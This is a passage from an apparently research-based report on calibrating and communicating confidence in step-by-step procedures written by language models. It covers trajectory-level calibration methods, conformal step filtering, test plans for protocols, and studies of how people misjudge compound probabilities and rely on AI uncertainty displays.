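Squaring makes large uncertainties count for more. If uncertainty is one minus the score and every weight is 1, the six-step protocol has a combined uncertainty of 0.125, while the average is 0.07. Doubling the weight of step 3 raises the combined uncertainty to 0.25. The formula can only rank procedures. Its results aren't probabilities of failure, since step 3 alone has a 30% chance of being wrong. Even the ranking can mislead, because adding the 14 extra steps with equal weights would lower the combined uncertainty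 to 0.07.

A version of SAUP with learned weights needs people to label the agent's situation at each step, which is expensive and may not carry over to more complex tasks. Every version also depends on good uncertainty estimates for single steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* describes a simpler variant that weights different kinds of action by rule of thumb.

A step in a laboratory protocol that uses up the only sample is no more likely to be wrong than its neighbours. Giving it a high weight would make the combined score a mixture of how likely a failure is and how serious it would be, and nobody could test that mixture by counting successes.

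### Fitting the rule to past runs

Instead of choosing a rule in advance, a developer can fit one to runs whose outcomes are known. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities in an agent's whole run. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the start and end, and how long the run is. A logistic regression converts them into a probability:

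1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of features, and w and b are the fitted weights and constant. A reduced version drops features that add little.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested the method mainly on agents answering questions. The table compares the reduced version with the average token probability in the last step, after a standard correction for overconfidence. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE has very hard questions from many subjects.

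| Questions | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Last step, corrected | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | Fitted to whole runs | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Last step, corrected | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | Fitted to whole runs | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Last step, corrected | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HLE | Fitted to whole runs | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

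The fitted method did better on every measure. On HLE, though, calibration improved greatly while AUROC hardly changed. The regression had probably learned how rarely the agent succeeded on these questions, but little about which ones it would get right.

Transfer between tasks supports this reading. A calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked answers on HLE as well as one fitted on HLE itself, with an AUROC of 0.645 for both. But its probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031.

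Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. It had a slightly better ECE than a calibrator fitted on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

The regression needs little data, which may be the most useful finding for anyone testing procedures. With 100 to 400 labelled SimpleQA runs, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks trained on the same runs. A laboratory could collect that many outcomes, but it would have to fit the weights to its own protocols.

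### Comparing the rules on real runs

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared the last score, the mean and the minimum for agents that stated a confidence with each action. The agents worked in two simulations, a household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The results here are for an agent with no extra checks.

| Task | Rule | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
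|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Last score | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.913 |
| ALFWorld | Mean | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.783 |
| ALFWorld | Minimum | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | Last score | 0.335 | 0.288 | 0.863 |
| WebShop | Mean | 0.342 | 0.305 | 0.758 |
| WebShop | Minimum | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.608 |

The minimum has the lowest ECE on both tasks, perhaps only because the agents were overconfident and the minimum is the lowest of the three numbers. The last score is by far the best at separating successes from failures. But no rule produced good probabilities. The agent completed 63.6% of the household tasks, so always predicting 63.6% would have given a Brier score of about 0.231, better than all three rules.

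The last score may rank so well because the agent gives it after seeing whether its plan is working. In these simulations, a successful run ends when the agent reaches the goal, while a failing run can go on to the 50-step limit. Neither the model that writes a guide nor someone reading it before starting has such evidence, so we should not expect an AUROC of 0.9 from the score of the guide's last written step.

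Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also kept the agent's earlier confidence scores and reasons for doubt in its context as it worked. On ALFWorld, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the last score from 0.306 to 0.109. A model scoring a written guide could likewise have its earlier doubts in its context when it scores the final step.

#### A test where no rule was reliable

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found much less agreement between tasks. They tested five models on four sets of tasks that require software tools, three of them in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They computed a score for each action from its token probabilities, combined the scores using several rules, and checked how well the combined scores predicted success.

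For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the mean score had an AUROC of 0.73 and the first score had an AUROC of 0.23. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum of the length-adjusted scores had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecom tasks. An AUROC of 0.24 means failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. Each set had only 50 to 200 tasks, so many of the differences could be due to chance, but some of the reversals were too large for that.

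Bouchard and Chauhan also built several weighted rules modelled on SAUP. Some gave more weight to later steps, and others to steps where the run had drifted from the original request or an action didn't fit the response it got. Across the 15 combinations of model and customer-service task, the best of these rules had an average AUROC of 0.434, compared with 0.426 for the same formula with equal weights. The best simple rule, the probability of the last action's text, averaged 0.53.

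Bouchard and Chauhan point out that this isn't a fair test of the original SAUP, because their records lacked the separate reasoning text and situation labels it uses. But the result does suggest that weighting can't help much when the step scores contain little information. Even the best simple rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, averaged only 0.62.

Methods that judged the whole run did better than token-based rules. Some had the model review the finished run and assess whether it had succeeded, while others used a program to compare the run with three new attempts at the same task. Over all four sets of tasks, the best review method for each combination averaged 0.69, the best comparison of the actions taken averaged 0.71, and the best token-based rule averaged 0.63. All three averages are biased upward because the best methods were chosen after the results were known.

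Repeating a task takes an agent a lot of resources, but a model can easily write three more versions of a guide. Checking whether the versions agree would still miss errors they share. A language model that compared pairs of customer-service runs judged that 95% of successful pairs had the same outcome, compared with 40% of failed pairs.

### Testing the number at every point of a run

If a system updates its confidence during a run, a test has to cover each update. Lin and colleagues call such a forecast calibrated only if it is calibrated at each step number separately. Among the runs that reach step 10 with a forecast of 80%, about 80% should succeed, and the same should be true at step 20.

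They also propose a summary measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). To compute it, an analyst pairs every forecast made during a set of runs with the final outcome of its run, then calculates the ECE over all the pairs. This requires labels only for final outcomes, not for individual steps.

TC-ECE is a weaker test than their definition because errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of success at 100 early points and 100 late points. The runs go on to succeed 90% of the time from the early points and 50% from the late ones. The success rate over all 200 points is 70%, so the TC-ECE is zero, even though each forecast is off by 20 percentage points. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate.

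#### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues compared agents' forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B searched for the answers to 300 HotpotQA questions, taking at most six steps per question. The other experiments used the ALFWorld runs from the section on how step errors add up. Each cell below gives the TC-ECE, then the AUROC.

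| Forecast | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that the whole task succeeds | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| The same, corrected with past outcomes | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | below 0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of the step confidences so far | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

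On HotpotQA, the stated forecast ranked the runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not clear after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number did better than the stated forecast on both measures, and Llama's stated forecasts ranked runs worse than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on HotpotQA ranked runs clearly better than the step number did, but their TC-ECE was 0.248, twice that of the smaller Qwen model.

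The step number helps predict whether a run on ALFWorld will succeed, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the step limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail, however confident the agent is.

The corrected Llama forecast has a TC-ECE of almost zero only because the correction left it with little information beyond the base rate, like Ada's forecast in the first section.

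#### What pooling hid

Qwen's forecasts on HotpotQA were 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. The TC-ECE of 0.125 doesn't show this shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. Correcting all the forecasts with a single formula lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but left the overconfidence at later steps almost unchanged.

The ALFWorld forecasts also shifted toward overconfidence as runs went on. Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points underconfident over the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident over the last ten. Llama's overconfidence grew from 30 points to 83. Gemini was overconfident from the start and became more overconfident, although only 13 of its forecasts came late in a run. In all four experiments, confidence was least reliable near the end of long runs, where a warning would have been most useful.

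A person following a written guide may see the opposite pattern. The weather-station guide has a 67% chance of working at the start, but if the first ten steps are right, the chance rises to about 82%, and an estimate of 67% would then be underconfident. Testers should expect the correct confidence to change along the way, and shouldn't assume that it changes in the same direction as for agents.

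### A test plan

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether it can rely on a model's confidence in the protocols the model writes. A plan for testing this would also work for installation guides.

1. Collect at least 100 protocols of the kind people will actually use, and record the confidence in each before anyone runs it. Run all of them, including those with low confidence. If testers skip those, nobody can find out whether the low figures were right.
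2. Write down what counts as success, and have someone who hasn't seen the confidence judge each result. The model that wrote the protocol shouldn't be the judge.
3. Prepare two simple forecasts for comparison. One gives every protocol the success rate of an earlier batch. The other uses only the number of steps.
4. Report the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC for the model and for both simple forecasts, on the same protocols.
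5. Split the results by length, for example into protocols with up to 10 steps, 11 to 20, and more than 20. For each group, give the number of protocols, the average confidence and the success rate.
6. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole protocols, never single steps.

The judge's mistakes can look like miscalibration in the model. If 80% of protocols work and the judge is wrong about one in ten, the recorded success rate will be 74%, and a perfectly calibrated model will seem six points overconfident. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used a language model as judge and found that it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so their results could contain errors of about this size.

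The length baseline is fair for a written protocol, whose length is known before anyone starts, but it would not be fair for a running agent, whose number of steps is known only at the end. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A baseline that used the final number of steps would therefore have relied on information about the outcome that was not available during the run.

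#### How many procedures are enough

With 100 protocols and a success rate of around 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A test of this size would usually detect that a model that assigns 90% confidence is right only 80% of the time, but it would miss a five-point overstatement more often than not. Halving the standard error takes 400 protocols.

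Splitting the results makes each figure less certain. With three equal groups by length, the standard error in each is about 7 points. Random gaps between confidence and success also inflate the ECE, because it averages their sizes regardless of direction, so they can't cancel out. If an analyst sorts 100 protocols into five equal groups by confidence and about 80% of each group work, even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.07. Lin and colleagues suggest simulating a perfectly calibrated forecaster on the same data to see how large the measure would be by chance.

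Adding testers reduces the standard error less than adding protocols does. If three people try each of the 100 protocols, treating the 300 results as independent would give a standard error of 2.3 points. But if a wrong temperature ruins a protocol for all three, their results amount to one result, and the standard error stays close to 4 points.

Resampling handles this. The analyst draws 100 protocols at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each protocol's steps and testers together. The analyst does this a few thousand times, computes the scores for each draw, and looks at how much they vary. Protocols that are variations on one template should stay together too. Any correction fitted to the data needs refitting in every draw. When Lin and colleagues skipped the refitting, the margins of error for their fitted forecasts were about half as wide as they should have been.

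The test results can then improve the confidence scores. In Lin and colleagues' data, a correction fitted to 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three times out of four, and one fitted to 200 runs almost always did. But more labels did not make the corrected scores better at separating good runs from bad ones.

### Removing the doubtful steps

Another approach is to change the text until high confidence is justified. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. When developers apply it to a model's answer, it removes the riskiest statements.

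Suppose the laboratory has 99 protocols in which experts have labelled every step, and a checker has given each step a risk score. For each protocol, the laboratory finds the limit, which is the highest threshold that keeps out every wrong step. It then sorts the 99 limits and uses the tenth lowest as its threshold. If a new protocol comes from the same source, its limit is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. If the laboratory keeps only the steps with risk scores below the threshold, the resulting text will therefore contain no wrong steps at least 90% of the time.

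This works even if the risk scores are poorly calibrated, although bad scores make the filter remove more steps. The guarantee holds on average over protocols like the 99, but not necessarily for each protocol or type of protocol.

#### Steps that depend on other steps

Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 version treats each statement independently. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example of why this fails for reasoning. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter removes the equation, "p² is even" has no support.

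*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) deals with this by using a language model to map which statements depend on which. Its filter removes a statement if its risk is above a threshold, set from labelled examples as before, or if anything it depends on is missing. A statement counts as correct only if everything it depends on is also correct. The map can be approximate, which matters because a perfect one would already show which statements were true.

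The method assumes that a statement that follows from some facts still follows when more correct statements are added. This is reasonable in mathematics but often false in procedures. For example, copying the readings from the weather station's old memory card fails if an added step erases the card first. A filter for procedures would also need information about which steps prevent others from working.

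Another difficulty is that an ordinary dependency map can't show that a claim follows from either one of two others, as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes. That paper extends the method to scientific text that a model corrects as it writes. Procedures have many such cases. For example, a user could save the old readings to a USB stick or to another computer, and the later copying step needs only one of the two.

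#### Whether the remaining steps are any use

A factual answer can still be helpful with a sentence removed, but a procedure usually doesn't work with a step missing. If the filter removed step 3 from the six-step protocol because of its 30% risk, and the later steps depended on it, only steps 1 and 2 would remain, and nobody could finish the experiment with them even if both were correct.

The feeding tube example is more serious. A filter that ignores dependence could remove the acidity check and leave accurate instructions for inserting the tube and starting to feed. A filter that respects dependence would also remove the feeding step, which is much safer but would leave the patient with a tube and no food. Stopping partway can itself cause harm, for example if the last remaining step of the weather-station guide erases the card.

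Filtering therefore suits the optional parts of a procedure, such as explanations and tips. For the steps themselves, it would make more sense to either release the complete procedure or hold it back for an expert to review. The laboratory would then need to check what the guarantee covers, because a withheld procedure is an empty text, which contains no errors and counts as a success. If the system holds back 50 of 100 protocols and 10 of the other 50 have a wrong step, it meets a guarantee of at most 10% errors, even though one in five of the released protocols is wrong.

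## How people judge and rely on step-by-step instructions

Even a well-tested confidence score helps little if people misread it. Someone about to follow a guide also forms their own opinion of whether it will work, based on the steps, the wording and any percentages attached. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people combine probabilities, mostly using marbles and short medical scenarios. Research on how people respond to AI-written text is newer and consists mainly of experiments in which people judge single answers, so it applies to procedures only by analogy.

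### Why a chain of likely steps looks safer than it is

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Tversky and Kahneman, describes three of these bets, which involve drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 0.50 |
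| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred to bet on seven reds in a row rather than on the single draw, and on the single draw rather than on at least one red in seven draws, even though the bet they chose was less likely to win both times.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. When people estimate the chance of seven reds in a row, they start from the 90% chance of one red and don't go down far enough. When they estimate the chance of at least one red in seven draws, they start from 10% and don't go up far enough. The same thing happens in arithmetic. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers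 in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

Both kinds of anchoring make readers too optimistic about a guide. Each of the twenty steps in the weather-station guide has a 98% chance of being right. Readers who start from that figure overestimate the chance that all twenty steps are right, which is 67%, and those who start from the 2% chance that a given step is wrong underestimate the chance of at least one error, which is 33%. Tversky and Kahneman drew the same conclusion about plans, such as developing a new product, and about complex systems, such as nuclear reactors.

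#### How large the error is

The bets show the direction of the error but little about its size, since someone only has to judge a 48% chance as slightly above 50% to choose wrongly. In two later studies, people were asked for numerical estimates.

In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had students watch a computer draw marbles from several boxes and then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) asked 215 doctors about outcomes that require two events to happen. Obstetricians considered a brow-first baby, which had to turn before it could be born vaginally. Lung specialists estimated the chance that a biopsy would reveal cancer, which requires the patient to have cancer and the biopsy to detect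 it.

| People | How they gave their estimates | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 students | From memory | 17 to 18 points |
| 21 students | From memory, in a second experiment | 20 points |
| 20 students | With their estimates for the single boxes on screen | 8 points |
| 67 obstetricians | Whole outcome first, then its parts | 13 points |
| 84 lung specialists | Whole outcome first, then its parts | 20 points |
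| 64 obstetricians | Parts first, then the whole outcome | 18 points |

The students' errors are measured against the true probabilities, but the doctors' are measured against the product of their own two estimates, so the doctors' errors come entirely from how they combined the parts. Of the 215 doctors, 78.1% rated the whole outcome at least as likely as one of its parts, which is impossible unless the other part is certain. Only one doctor gave exactly the product. The 78.1% leaves out some poor estimates. For example, it would not include a doctor who gave each part 70% and the whole 69%, although the product is 49%.

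Among the students who worked from memory, a weighted average fitted most people's estimates better than a product did. If a is the lower of two probabilities and b the higher, this estimate is

0.8a + 0.2b

For two steps at 80% and 90%, the weighted average gives 82%, whereas the product is 72%. A weighted average can never fall below its lowest component, so it has the same fault as averaging step scores. It does rank outcomes fairly well, which may be why people don't notice the fault.

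Not everyone averages. When the single estimates were on screen, the product fitted nine of the 20 students better, the weighted average fitted ten better, and both fitted one student equally well. Asking doctors for the parts first had no such benefit. The visible numbers may have made the calculation easier for the students, or it may have helped that most of them had taken a statistics course and that they earned more for accurate estimates. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) found that people use different strategies in different situations, but that all of them lead to overestimation.

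#### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose a guide has twenty steps, each marked 98%. A reader who averages these numbers would expect the guide to work 98% of the time, 31 points above the product of 67%. A reader who erred only as much as the doctors, by 13 to 20 points, would still expect 80% to 87%. These figures extrapolate from experiments with two events, but a reader will probably overrate the guide either way. The exception is when errors cluster so heavily that the true success rate approaches 98%, in which case the average happens to be about right.

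Experience alone may not correct the mistake. When Nilsson and colleagues let students see more marbles, the students got better at ranking the joint events but overestimated their probabilities by about as much as before. Arkes and colleagues found no clear link between a doctor's years since qualifying and the size of the error. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could discover their miscalibration by tracking how often the things they called 90% likely happened, but people don't naturally group events this way. Someone who follows a few guides a year has even fewer outcomes to learn from.

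There is therefore a strong case for doing the calculation for the reader. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* argues that people probably cannot estimate accumulated risk accurately without help. In its simulated navigation task, novices made better decisions when they were given computed estimates of the risk of flying through bad weather.

### When multiplying makes a good plan look hopeless

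People who do multiply can make the opposite error. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so no more than about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

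The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which combines three mistakes.

The most important mistake is to multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier steps succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should go up. A guide can avoid this mistake by using each step's hazard, which is its chance of failing given that all earlier steps succeeded. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to assume earlier success tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

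Forecasters also forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, so failing at one of them need not be fatal.

People avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose a cautious reviewer never gives any step more than 95%. The reviewer's figure for a 20-step guide can't exceed 36%, even if each step is really 99.5% reliable and the guide works 90% of the time. Dividing the same instructions into 40 shorter steps would lower the maximum to 13%, because the reviewer can't give the shorter steps the higher confidence they should get.

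Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. One of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far more likely than the rest. In the same discussion, a commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. The evidence on both sides is thin, mainly one surprising election and one person's recollection. But the formula is exact when its inputs are hazards, so the objection applies to the numbers people usually put in.

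### What readers infer from wording and length

Many guides give no percentages, so readers have to judge reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this with answers to questions. The 301 participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants couldn't see the models' confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities.

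Participants who read the models' normal explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They were also worse than the models' own confidence scores at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the explanations left out some of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If readers respond to instructions in the same way, a guide with more steps may seem more thorough and therefore more reliable, even though it has more chances to fail.

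Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. This helps only if the confidence score is informative. For the small models whose stated confidence hardly fell at their first wrong step, matching the wording to that number would only have reassured readers.

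Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this with trivia answers introduced by different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The figure was 68% after "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular degree of confidence. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, chance could explain the gap between 52% and 68%, but not the one between 4% and 92%.

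#### First-person doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the responses expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, relied less on its wrong answers, and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal expressions of doubt were less effective.

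Later evidence suggests that this result does not extend to every kind of caution. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with inaccurate AI output. In one of them, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. That warning is the same for every answer, so it does not indicate which ones are doubtful. More specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail did help people find errors in three kinds of task.

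Similarly, a hedge at the start of a guide may make the reader more careful, but it doesn't identify which of the twenty steps needs the care.

### Uncertainty for the whole answer, each step or each word

An obvious remedy is to show uncertainty in more detail. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people, nearly all graduates and none working in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, of which four were right and four were wrong. They could follow links in the answers or use a search panel.

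The participants were randomly divided into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The third, the step group, saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth, the word group, saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
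|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy, and the three groups that saw them scored slightly below the group that didn't. People in every group accepted about half or more of the wrong answers.

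Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, these two effects largely cancelled out, and people did not get more answers right overall. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it visual noise. The increase in agreement was only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

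People who saw the step display were less confident in their own answers than the group without uncertainty information, yet they checked less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the other group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the displayed percentages as a check and used them in place of outside sources.

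The display may have helped people in the step group choose which answers to check, even though it reduced how many they checked. They checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. If the display did help them choose, that was not enough to improve their accuracy. Many who checked still missed the error because the questions were hard.

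#### What the step result means for a guide

If users of the weather-station guide checked steps as often as these participants clicked links, and repaired every wrong step they checked, the guide would work for 84% of them at the 55.7% checking rate and 76% at the 31.8% rate. The higher rate would cut the failure rate per step from 2% to about 0.9%. Real checks don't lead to a repair every time, so the difference would be smaller, but a display meant to warn people could still leave them worse off.

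The experiment cannot show whether this would happen. Its steps were arguments for and against a claim, and nobody had to carry them out. The model's percentages were not tested for calibration, and better-calibrated ones might have helped. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the percentages were computed, so the drop in checking may have come from the diagram, which made the reasoning look complete, rather than from the level of detail.

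A related experiment suggests that good calibration would not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check single sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated. People still over-relied on it when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found.

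The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Using its verdicts where it was confident, and the verdicts of people who saw the evidence-only version where it was not, raised this to 91.3%. But as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and displays that included the AI's conclusions became harmful.

For a procedure, the equivalent of evidence might be a link to the manual page that a command came from. Readers can use the link to verify the command, whereas a 98% confidence score gives them a reason to stop checking.

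### Trust and checking can come apart

The step display reduced how much people checked the AI's answers without increasing their confidence in the answers or their agreement with them. A survey of everyday chatbot use also suggests that how much people check doesn't depend only on how much they trust the answers.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Only 36.6% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more reported checking about as much as people who trusted them less (correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17).

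Checking may simply be a habit for such users. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% named facts, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% output for work. A user with this habit might check the temperatures in a laboratory protocol but overlook a missing step because it has no number to verify.

The survey is limited because it measured trust and checking with one statement each, which tends to hide weak relationships, and because most respondents were students. After Pyae removed five people who gave the same response to every statement, the correlation between trust and checking was −0.12, which is still compatible with no relationship or a modest negative one.

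People may also check less than they say. In Villavicencio's study, participants given no uncertainty information reported searching the internet for about half of the questions, but searches were recorded for only about a third. Some may have searched outside the panel provided, and others may have remembered searching more often than they did.

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that researchers often merge: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. Someone may suspect an error and not check, or check and fail to find it. All 18 studies in their review examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine checking and two examine suspicion. When an intervention changes people's decisions, it is often unclear which of the earlier stages it affected.

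### From judging answers to following instructions

People can get poor results from good advice even when it contains no planted errors. In a University of Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. Blanchard and colleagues report that these people identified relevant conditions and chose the right course of action less often than the same models did alone. They also did no better than people who used their usual resources.

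A model tested alone receives the whole scenario, but a person using one has to decide which details to mention, understand the reply and choose what to do with it. A mistake at any of these points can make the person go wrong even if the model can give correct advice. For example, if someone asks for an installation guide without mentioning their operating system version, a model that can give the right commands for every version may still supply the wrong ones. A confidence score measured on complete descriptions would then be too high for the guides people actually get.

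The Oxford trial concerned decisions, as does most research on AI advice. The studies in Blanchard's review cover trivia, medical questions, product choices, mazes and similar tasks. As the review describes them, none has people carry out a written procedure. One comes fairly close: its researchers inserted plausible false information into a model's responses while people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. They recorded behaviour such as copying and pasting, but participants did not have to take the trips they planned.

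Relying on step-by-step instructions could be more or less dangerous than relying on an answer to a question. People usually decide once whether to accept an answer, but a guide requires a decision at every step, and each step that works may make them more willing to trust the next. That trust is partly justified, since early success is evidence that the writer understood the task, but it could also lead people to stop checking just before a step that erases something. However, a faulty command often produces an error message, while a wrong trivia answer comes with no such warning. Results from question answering may therefore make visible errors seem more dangerous than they are and provide little evidence about silent ones.

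The Active Site trial had people carry out long laboratory tasks with AI help, but it did not establish which of the models' instructions were wrong. The missing measurement is how often users notice, check and successfully repair a wrong step, with separate figures for visible and hidden errors. Researchers could obtain it by planting known errors in otherwise working guides and recording what people do at each step. Until they do this with ordinary users, figures like the 80% repair rate in the weather-station example are assumptions.

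## How to state confidence in a procedure

A percentage beside each step can make readers check less, so the form of a confidence statement matters as well as its accuracy. A good statement leads readers to do something useful at the right step.

### What each form lets the user do

| Form | Example for the weather-station guide | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One figure for the whole | "About a 67% chance of working" | Decide whether to start, or choose between two guides |
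| A mark on doubtful steps | "Less certain" beside one step | Decide where to spend time checking |
| A reason for the doubt | "Some versions of the software keep older readings in a second folder" | Work out whether the problem applies to them |
| An observable check | "You should now see a file for every month since you started" | Find out whether the step worked |

An overall confidence figure for a guide, such as 67%, is most useful before the user starts. After that, it doesn't help them find which step might be wrong. Marking the doubtful steps does, and if the writer also explains each doubt, users know what to check for and can apply knowledge the writer lacks, such as which version of the software they have.

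An observable check gives the user new evidence about their own attempt, whereas the other forms only report what the writer believes. This matters for language models, because those Theron tested were about as confident in their first wrong step as in their correct ones. Even a model that would never mark a step as doubtful can write a check that reveals the error.

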